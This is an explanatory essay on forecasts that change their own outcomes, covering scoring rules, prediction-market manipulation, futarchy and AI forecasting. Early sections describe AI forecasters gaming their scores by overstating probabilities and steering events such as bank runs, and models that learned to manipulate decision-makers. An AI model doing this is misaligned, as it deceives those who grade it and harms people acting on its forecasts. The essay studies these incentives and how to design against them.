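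The reasoning assumes that the chance stays at 60% whatever she says. Suppose instead that people react to the forecast, and that 60% and 99% are both self-consistent. Publishing 60% gives an expected squared error of 0.24, while publishing 99% gives 0.0099. Both forecasts are honest, but she scores better by publishing 99%, even if the event is a bank run that ruins thousands of depositors. Abram Demski's 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* describes this danger informally. The makers of its forecasting system want only accuracy, but the system ends up interfering with the world.

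### Scores that reward exaggeration

The best-scoring forecast may not even be honest. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI publishes a chance p of a bank run, and readers' reactions make the actual chance

R(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, but the AI can reduce it to 0.054 by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the actual chance 94.6%. The Brier score therefore rewards the AI both for making a run likely and for overstating how likely it is.

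Switching to another proper scoring rule does not solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every rule that makes honesty the only best policy when nobody reacts, some reactions give a dishonest forecast a better expected score, even if only one forecast is self-consistent. The size of the misstatement depends on the forecaster's influence, which the slope of the response function measures. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the misstatement is at most this slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the earlier retraining example, the optimal forecast of 75% was 2.5 points too high, which is exactly this limit. In simulations of events with five possible outcomes, the average misstatement was about the same as setting one probability 7 points too high and another 7 points too low.

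For yes-or-no events, a specially designed score can make the misstatement as small as the designer likes, provided the slope has a known limit. But the score has to reward accuracy very unevenly. For example, it might pay a human expert millions of dollars for precision near 67% and a few cents for the same precision near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the misstatement. Even with two outcomes, the special score favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, so a forecaster would not be indifferent between self-consistent forecasts of 60% and 99%. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation, but in a model that also includes audits.

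Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces. If two independent cases receive the same forecast p, one way to estimate the squared gap is

(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

where each y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average of this product is (p − R(p))². It is zero for 60% and for 99% if both are self-consistent, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer either, and it is above zero for any other forecast that would turn out wrong. The drawback is that this needs at least two cases in which people react to the same forecast in the same way. It can't grade a forecast of a single election.

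### Grading a warning that people heeded

Another approach is to publish a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers order social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents one. No single forecast is correct, because a forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and a lower one allows it. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whichever policy the government chooses. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly publishes a separate temperature forecast for each scenario of future pollution.

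Conditioning a forecast on a policy works only if the forecast affects the outcome through that policy alone. If a frightening forecast also persuades people to stay at home voluntarily, the number of cases without a distancing order still depends on the forecast. The forecaster would have to condition on that voluntary behaviour as well.

A conditional forecast is also only partly testable. If a forecaster predicts few illnesses with distancing and many without it, and the government orders distancing, only the first prediction can be checked. The same problem arises whenever people heed a warning. Comparing places that heeded the warning with places that ignored it can mislead, because the places may differ in other ways. Boeken and colleagues mention that some researchers avoid the problem by forecasting Covid cases only a short time ahead, before new policies can have much effect. Such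 forecasts are easier to grade but less useful for choosing a policy.

Withholding some warnings at random is a more direct test. Suppose software warns a factory 500 times that a machine has a 60% chance of breaking down within a week. The factory hides 100 of these warnings, picked at random, and services the machine after each of the other 400. If 58 of the 100 unserviced machines break down, the forecast was about right. If 80 of the 400 serviced machines, or 20%, also break down, servicing prevented about 38 breakdowns per 100 machines. A calibration check on all 500 warnings would find breakdowns in only 28% of cases, which would make a good forecast look badly wrong.

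Withholding forecasts also fixes the forecaster's incentives. If the factory pays her only for accuracy on hidden forecasts, and she can't tell in advance which ones it will hide, she can't improve her score by influencing what happens, so an ordinary proper scoring rule works again. Oesterheld and colleagues note similar proposals to have AI forecasters predict what would happen in a world that their predictions cannot influence.

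In this example, the test leads to about 38 avoidable breakdowns, and its estimate of 58% still has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A factory might accept this, but a hospital could rarely justify hiding warnings it already trusts, so silent trials usually come before a model goes into use. This test can't be used for a pandemic forecast because a single case leaves nothing to randomise.

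### Forecasters who compete

Using conditional forecasts to choose an action creates a new opportunity for manipulation. In an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm (2010), repeated in Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has a 25% chance. If the adviser reports this honestly, the decision-maker chooses A and the adviser's expected squared error is 0.25. If the adviser instead says that A has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses B, and the expected error falls to 0.1875 because B's outcome is easier to predict. The false forecast for A is never scored, since nobody tries A. Othman and Sandholm proved that, with one adviser, no score that treats all outcomes alike can both prevent this and let the decision-maker always take the best action.

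Hudson avoids the problem by having two or more forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is their accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action, because that makes everyone's forecast more accurate.

Suppose A has a 50% chance of success but both forecasters say 20%. The decision-maker chooses B, which both forecast equally well, so both score zero. If the decision-maker goes by the most favourable forecast for each action, either forecaster can get A chosen by honestly reporting 50%. The honest forecaster's expected squared error is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09 and the other loses 0.09. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker picks the best action and all the forecasters report its chances honestly.

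The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. It also requires a decision-maker who commits to using the most favourable forecast when the forecasters disagree, although averaging also works with two forecasters. In a simple simulated environment, models trained to compete did not learn to manipulate, and models that had already learned to manipulate stopped after this training. Competition can't help if a forecaster has an outside interest in the decision, such as shares in the company that sells B.

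Randomising the decision is an alternative that needs only one forecaster. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that honest forecasts are possible if every action has some chance of being taken. If the decision-maker takes an action only a tenth of the time, an error in forecasting its outcome counts ten times as much when the action is taken. But Hudson points out that few people could commit to occasionally taking an action they believe is terrible.

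### Bettors who change the outcome

Prediction markets spread forecasting among many people. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, the market price comes close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little weight in the market. But such a market is still vulnerable to people who can change the event directly.

On 30 October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a call about the company's results by listing "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that people had been betting on which words someone would say during the call, with $84,000 at stake. DL News reports that Armstrong said he wanted to get the words in before the call ended, and that bettors celebrated. A bettor who had studied every earlier call could have lost to one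 who guessed that Armstrong was watching the odds.

Traders can also change an outcome for profit. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin rises over a five-minute window. A holder can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%. The rise was about 3.9 times as large when the bet was still close to even, which is when a small push is most likely to decide it. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news should have lasted.

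Dai and colleagues then examined the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading. When this trading went against a side priced at a 90–100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. This probably overstates the effect of manipulation, because a burst of late trading would reverse the result of some bets, whatever its cause. The researchers also identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in these windows and broke even in the others. They chose the accounts by their profits, so some owners may have been lucky.

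Better evidence came from a rule change in August, after the first version of the study appeared on 30 June. Polymarket began to settle the contract on Bitcoin's average price over the final 60 seconds, so a push that lasts ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. The signs of manipulation largely disappeared, and late pushes against the favoured side no longer won more often than in normal windows. A longer contract window seems to work too, since late trading had risen by only about 7% in Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract.

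Earlier research had found little reason to worry about manipulation, but it dealt mainly with traders who push the market price away from the true probability. Other traders can profit by correcting that. In the Bitcoin windows, the manipulators changed the event itself, so traders who bet on what would otherwise have happened lost money. Market organisers can reduce this risk by choosing outcomes that cost more to change than anyone could win by changing them.

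### Authorities that act on forecasts

A regulator or central bank may act on a market's forecast as a matter of policy, and traders who know the policy will allow for it. Imagine a troubled bank whose shares are worth $4 without a rescue and $9 with one. The regulator will rescue the bank if its share price falls below $6. At a price of $4, traders expect a rescue and buy until the price nears $9. But at $9 the regulator does nothing, so the shares are really worth $4. No price is self-consistent, because the response function drops from $9 to $4 when the price reaches $6.

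Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analysed this circularity in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010) and found that a regulator's own information complements the market's. If a healthy bank's shares are also worth $9, the regulator can't tell from the price alone whether a bank is healthy or is a troubled one that traders expect it to save. It needs its own inspectors to interpret the price, so it can't save money by watching the market instead.

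In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford found a similar problem. If a central bank changes interest rates whenever private forecasts of inflation move away from 2%, and forecasters expect this to work, they will all forecast 2%. The forecasts will be accurate but won't help the central bank set interest rates. Forecasters will also have no reason to do research, much like the traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's perfectly efficient market. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank can use private forecasts as one source of information but should also rely on its own model of the economy.

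### Do conditional prices show causes?

Decision markets combine conditional forecasts with betting. Tesla's board, for example, could set up two markets on the company's future share price, one where all bets are cancelled unless the board fires Elon Musk and one where they are cancelled unless he stays. If the first market predicts a higher share price than the second, the board fires him. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed governing whole organisations this way, which he calls futarchy.

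The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that conditional prices show what tends to accompany a decision, not what the decision causes. Suppose replacing Musk would help Tesla, but traders have heard that the head of the board hates him. Firing him would suggest that the rumour is true and that she may harm Tesla in other ways to hurt him. The price conditional on firing him would then be low, even though firing him would help.

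Dynomight also gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. When the market closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Traders who expect to learn before the close which way coin B always lands should pay nearly $1 for it. If it always lands heads, they win, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses and they get their money back. When someone ran this as a real market, traders bid coin B far above coin A.

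In that version, the prices were right by the time the market closed. Dynomight therefore proposed another, in which the organiser has a small chance each day of revealing whether coin B always lands heads, and an equal chance of closing the market without warning. Coin B should then trade at about 74 cents, so if the market closes before the reveal, the organiser flips the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the loss can be much larger. If coin B had just a 45% chance of always landing heads, it would still trade at about 62 cents and be chosen over coin A.

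Changing the payouts doesn't help as long as the organiser refunds bets on the option not chosen. Two traders may agree about how coin B lands when it is flipped but disagree about how it would have landed when it isn't. They will pay the same price for the contract, so the price can't reflect their disagreement.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both coin markets give misleading prices. He attributes this to traders setting a price before new information appears, when the decision depends on that information. His remedy is to let people with inside knowledge trade and to announce the decision just before making it. If the right time to decide is uncertain, the organiser can hold a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision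 uses information that the prices lack.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision itself. Suppose a bailout would help the economy in a crisis, but traders expect the market to approve one only if a crisis is coming. Approval is then a sign of a coming crisis, so the price conditional on a bailout may be lower than the price conditional on no bailout, in which case the market rejects a useful policy.

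Hanson's answer is partly right. Just before the close, everyone can see which option is ahead, so the decision gives traders little new information about the economy. But the price of the losing option can stay wrong, because the organiser will refund all bets on it. If the bailout is behind, a trader who knows it would help earns nothing by correcting its price, unless the correction is large enough to change the decision. The single adviser could lie about action A for the same reason. Boards and governments also keep secrets and choose their own timing, so Dynomight's warning should apply to conditional prices unless the organiser has taken Hanson's precautions.

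Both sides agree that making some decisions at random can show what a policy causes, but they disagree about whether this is practical. In one of Hanson's schemes, the decision-maker rolls two dice and, if both show one, tosses a coin to choose the policy. Traders bet on what will happen in that case, which has a 1 in 36 chance. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that such bets are too easy to manipulate because they so rarely count. If they count 1% of the time and officials otherwise follow the prices 80% of the time, a bad contractor could risk about 160 times the value of a government contract on pushing up its own price and still break even on average. Honest traders would have little reason to bet against the contractor, because their money would be tied up in a bet that the organiser will almost certainly cancel.

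An organiser could reduce this second problem by running 100 such markets at once and announcing that only one, chosen at random, will count. Traders could then use the same money in all 100. That would suit an organisation with many similar decisions, but it would not help a board deciding once whether to fire its chief executive.

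## What can still be forecast about an adapting system?

Between 1999 and 2010, weather forecasts for six Swiss cities became steadily more accurate, but forecasts of company profits and Chinese art prices did not. Cueni and Frey (2014), in *Forecasts and Reactivity*, compared the three because the weather cannot react to a forecast, while investors and art buyers can. They measured the median error each year as a percentage of the actual figure (Frey 2017, *Reactivity in Economic Science*). The fall in the weather error was statistically significant. If anything, the errors for profits and art rose slightly, though this could be due to chance.

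Cueni and Frey attribute the difference to reactivity. Buyers who read that Chinese art will become more expensive may buy now or switch to other art, and either response changes the price the expert was trying to forecast.

Differences between the three fields other than reactivity could also explain the result. Weather forecasters can keep improving their models of a system whose physical laws stay the same. The European weather centre ECMWF reports in *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* that a system upgrade brought the largest gain in skill in over a decade. If nobody found comparable improvements for profits or art, errors in those fields would have stayed level even without any reaction to the forecasts. The period also included two stock market crashes, which made profits unusually hard to forecast. There were only twelve yearly figures for each field.

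Forecasters' incentives differ too. An analyst may flatter a company to stay on good terms with its managers, and an auction house may set a low estimate to attract bidders. In an earlier abstract, Cueni and Frey treat such incentives as a result of reactivity, but the incentives could distort a forecast even if nobody reacted to it. Some errors are avoidable. NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026) describes how surveyed forecasters extrapolated recent trends during the 2008 financial crisis, while a machine-learning model used warning signs from credit markets, which had moved before profits fell.

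Reactions can also make profit forecasts more accurate, since managers who want to meet analysts' expectations can delay a cost or bring forward a sale. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the error comes from reactions to the forecasts. A better test would be to publish some forecasts and withhold others within the same market.

### AI forecasters and human experts

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported a more direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus.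 Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had won by 20 points.

Neither comparison separates reactive questions from non-reactive ones. ForecastBench divides its questions into "dataset" questions, which come from regular data series, and "market" questions, from forecasting platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the dataset questions include interest rates, share prices and temperatures. The dataset questions therefore mix outcomes people can change with outcomes they can't.

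*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports results by question source for an AI forecaster, but not for people. The table shows the AI's Brier Index, which is 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always forecasting 50%. There were 40 questions from each source, many with several dates.

| Question | Can people affect the outcome? | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Will a share price be higher? | Yes | 49.6 |
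| Will an economic series be higher? | Yes | 53.2 |
| Will a French town be warmer? | No | 60.8 |
| Will a fact on Wikipedia change? | Yes | 83.0 |

The share prices fit Cueni and Frey's view, but the Wikipedia facts don't. The system forecast those facts much better than it forecast the weather, even though they concerned new vaccines, chess ratings and swimming records, which all depend on people. The temperature score came from a simple statistical model that used past years' temperatures and no weather forecast, so a meteorologist could have predicted the next week's temperatures better. Even so, a question that depends on people can be easy to forecast if they can't change the answer much before the deadline.

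On market questions, forecasters usually receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the AI systems or human groups on ForecastBench reliably beat that price, and 442 did worse. A system can therefore match superforecasters on these questions largely by staying close to the price. Murphy's system also did not beat the price by a statistically significant margin, but it clearly beat simple base rates on the dataset questions.

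Some systems may be doing better in private. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If that is true, other traders have a strong reason to copy it, and the profit should shrink as they do.

### How far a price will move

The direction of a share price is hard to forecast, but its volatility, meaning how much it moves in either direction, is much easier. Large moves tend to follow large moves, and quiet days tend to follow quiet days. Robert Engle published a model of this pattern in 1982, and Tim Bollerslev extended it in 1986. With made-up numbers, and returns in per cent, Bollerslev's version might be

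tomorrow's variance = 0.05 + 0.10 × (today's return)² + 0.85 × (today's forecast variance)

The variance is the square of the typical daily move. In this example it averages 1, so the price typically moves by about 1% a day. If the price falls 5% on a day when the forecast variance was 1, the variance forecast for the next day is 0.05 + 2.5 + 0.85 = 3.4, or a typical move of about 1.8%. Half of the extra variance fades in about 14 trading days. A 5% rise would give the same forecast, because the formula squares the return.

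In 1998 Torben Andersen and Bollerslev tested forecasts of the daily volatility of two exchange rates. They measured volatility from price changes every five minutes and found that the forecasts explained roughly 40–50% of its variation. By comparison, even good predictors of next month's return on American shares mostly explain less than 1% of its variation.

Traders can compete away a predictable return because they know whether to buy or sell the share. If they can forecast only that the price will move a lot, they don't know which to do. They can still bet on the size of the move with options, contracts that become more valuable when large moves are likely. If traders expect a turbulent month, they bid up the price of options until the bet is no longer profitable. The month can still be turbulent, just as the biased coin stayed biased whatever traders paid for the contract on it.

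Some reactions strengthen the pattern. Many funds reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and if they all sell in a falling market, they push prices down further. On 5 February 2018, funds that had bet on volatility staying low had to buy volatility contracts as it rose. The VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, rose from about 17 to 37 that day.

Volatility forecasts are better at predicting how long turbulence will last than when it will start. In the example, the forecast for the day of the 5% fall was a typical move of 1%. A forecaster who knows tomorrow's likely volatility can set aside enough money to cover losses, but still has to allow for a shock that recent data don't suggest.

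### Quantities that can't change quickly

The Wikipedia questions were easy partly because the answers could change only slowly. None of the 20 vaccines appeared, because developing a vaccine takes years and the questions covered at most three months. No chess player in the ten questions about ratings gained 1%. For a player rated 2,750, that is 27.5 points, and a top player gains only 5 for beating an equal. Gaining 1% would therefore take about six such wins in a row, and many games between top players end in draws.

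Similar limits apply to anything that accumulates. Suppose a country has 10 million cars, 5% of them electric, and buyers replace 700,000 cars a year. Even if all new cars were electric from tomorrow and no electric cars were scrapped, the electric share would reach only 12% after a year. A forecast that it will stay below 15% will be right whether people ignore it, believe it or try to prove it wrong, unless they import cars or scrap old ones much faster than before. People's reactions could still make a forecast of next year's electric car sales wrong.

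Accounting can also limit an outcome. Investors in American shares together own the whole market, so before costs their average return has to equal the market's. If index funds, which hold the whole market, charge 0.1% a year and the other investors pay 1%, the others will earn about 0.9 percentage points less on average. William Sharpe published this argument in 1991, and it remains true even if investors respond by moving to index funds.

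McCloskey, in *The Art of Forecasting*, gives another reason to forecast quantities rather than prices. When an economist forecasts a profitable price change, anyone can ask why the economist isn't rich. This objection applies only to profitable forecasts, and McCloskey notes that forecasts of quantities normally aren't profitable. A farm economist may know roughly how much wheat is in the ground but have no way to make money from it.

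The limit has to apply to the quantity being forecast. The number of houses in a city may grow by only 1% a year while their price jumps by 20%. People can also move activity outside what is measured, as the banks did when they shifted customers into accounts that weren't counted.

### Forecasting before people can react

A short forecast horizon can also limit how much people can change the outcome. In an epidemic, most people who will die in the next week or two are already infected, so even a perfect response to today's forecast would prevent few of those deaths.

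*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed 79 weeks of American forecasts, from April 2020 to October 2021. An ensemble that combined many teams' forecasts was the most accurate. Its error one to four weeks ahead was 39% lower than that of a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at last week's level. The error measure penalised ranges that were too wide and ranges that missed the outcome.

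Accuracy fell as the horizon grew. Across the teams, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors at that horizon were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. But the longer forecasts were still useful. The best model's average error was about 30% below the baseline's at one week and 43% below it at four weeks, because the baseline, which assumes no change, lost accuracy even faster.

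The forecasts were least reliable when deaths were changing quickly, which is when the forecasts mattered most. They tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. The ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time overall, but less than 80% of the time during fast-changing waves in states such as North Dakota and Florida.

New COVID-19 cases respond to behaviour sooner than deaths do, and they were harder to forecast. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found that only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for state-level cases, whereas 18 of 28 models had beaten it for deaths. As three large waves grew, the 95% ranges for cases contained less than half of the outcomes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. Forecasters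 of deaths could also use reported cases as an early signal, an advantage unrelated to people's reactions.

Reactions probably explain some of these failures. According to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, models forecast cases poorly in autumn 2020, when governments were changing restrictions rapidly. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* found that the forecasts tended to predict much larger peaks than occurred, as they would if people heeded warnings. But a model that extrapolates growth for too long makes the same mistake even if nobody responds.

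American governments did not order people to stay at home for influenza, which makes it a useful comparison with COVID-19. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that the ensemble's 95% range contained 90% of outcomes at one week and 84% at four weeks in the first season, and 86% and 78% in the second. Accuracy also fell when hospital admissions were changing fast. Forecasting several weeks ahead or around turning points is therefore difficult even without a strong reaction to the forecast, so the COVID-19 figures can't show how much reactions added to the difficulty.

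### Forecasting the reaction

Sometimes the reaction is regular enough to forecast. In 1995 Rosemarie Nagel published an experiment in which each player picked a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won. The average can't exceed 100, so no one should pick more than 67. If everyone realises this, no one should pick more than 44, and so on. If all players are perfectly rational and know that the others are too, they should all pick 0.

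In the first round, the average was about 37 and nobody picked 0. Many guesses fell near 33 or 22. A player who expects the others to choose at random, and so to average 50, should pick 33. One who expects the others to pick 33 should pick 22. Most people seem to have reasoned only one or two steps ahead. An outsider who knew this could have forecast a winning number of about 25, a far better forecast than the theoretical answer of 0.

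Publishing such a forecast in this game could make it wrong. If the organiser announced that the average would be 37 and everyone believed it, they would all pick about 25. With everyone responding this way, R(p) = 2p/3, and only a forecast of 0 is self-consistent. But if half the players ignored the announcement and still averaged 37, R(p) would be p/3 + 18.5, and an announced average of 27.75 would come true.

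Players' depth of reasoning varies with their experience and with who they are. Guesses in Nagel's experiment fell over the next three rounds as players saw the results. When Richard Thaler ran the same game for readers of the *Financial Times* in 1997, the average was about 19 and the winning number was 13. A forecaster who expected the readers to behave like Nagel's players would have overestimated the average by about 18 points. As with the base rates of adaptation for countermeasures against terrorism, the past reactions used for a forecast have to come from similar people in a similar situation.

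### One forecast from start to finish

Frey argues that forecasting social behaviour with the precision of natural science would require knowing the type, direction, strength and speed of every reaction, which he considers impossible for current problems. But a forecaster often needs only a rough idea of these reactions, which can be enough to decide what kind of forecast to publish.

Suppose a water company wants to forecast how full its reservoir will be in 90 days. It is now 60% full. Customers use 0.5% of its capacity a day and rivers add 0.1%, so if nobody reacts to the forecast, it will fall to 24%. The regulator will ban garden watering if the published forecast is below 30%.

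The company first asks who will see the forecast. Households, farmers and the regulator all will, so it is public. Keeping it secret would avoid the reactions, but people need the warning.

Next the company asks **who gains by acting**. Farmers gain by filling private ponds before a shortage. Each household gains little from saving water, but many will do so out of a sense of duty. Nobody gains from proving the company wrong. If some people did, like the wheat growers who cut production to discredit an economist, they could act to make an exact figure wrong, so a range would be safer.

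The third question is **how hard it is to adapt**. Taking shorter showers is easy, and in earlier droughts households responded to a forecast this low by saving enough water to reduce total use by 10%. Over 90 days, the same reduction would save 4.5% of the reservoir's capacity. Pumping water into ponds is harder, and the farmers' ponds can hold only 1.5% of the reservoir's capacity. Publishing a forecast of 24% would therefore leave the reservoir at about 27%, 3 points above the forecast.

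Then the company asks **how fast people can adapt**. Households can respond within days and farmers within a week or two, so both matter for this forecast. A pipeline from another region would take two years, so the company can ignore it.

Last, it works out **the sign of the feedback**. A lower forecast makes households save, which raises the water level, so their feedback is negative. It makes farmers take more water, so theirs is positive. The households' effect is larger, and the overall feedback is negative. If the net saving is proportional to how far the forecast is below 30%, then without a ban

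R(p) = 24 + 0.5 × (30 − p)

and the self-consistent forecast is 26%.

But publishing 26% would trigger the ban. Suppose the ban cuts total use by 20%, including voluntary savings. That saves 9% of the reservoir's capacity, and after the farmers take their 1.5%, the reservoir ends up 31.5% full. If the company publishes 31.5% instead, there is no ban and nobody saves water, so the level falls to 24%. No single figure comes true, because the regulator's rule makes the response jump at 30%.

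The company should therefore publish a conditional forecast of 26% without a ban and 31.5% with one. It should also give a range around each figure, because the rain is uncertain and the estimates of people's reactions come from only a few droughts. The regulator can then choose a policy without making the forecast false, as long as households and farmers respond to the warning as they did before.

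A point forecast is enough for next week. The reservoir should be 57.2% full, and even an immediate 10% fall in total use would leave it only 0.35 percentage points higher. The company should publish only a range for next summer. Farmers may have dug larger ponds and households may have bought tanks by then, so their past reactions are a poor guide to how strongly they will react next time.

After the 90 days, the company should recalculate the forecast using the rain that fell and compare the expected water use with its meter readings. This separates an error about the weather from an error about people. It also gives the company another measurement of how customers respond to the warning, although a change in use could have other causes.
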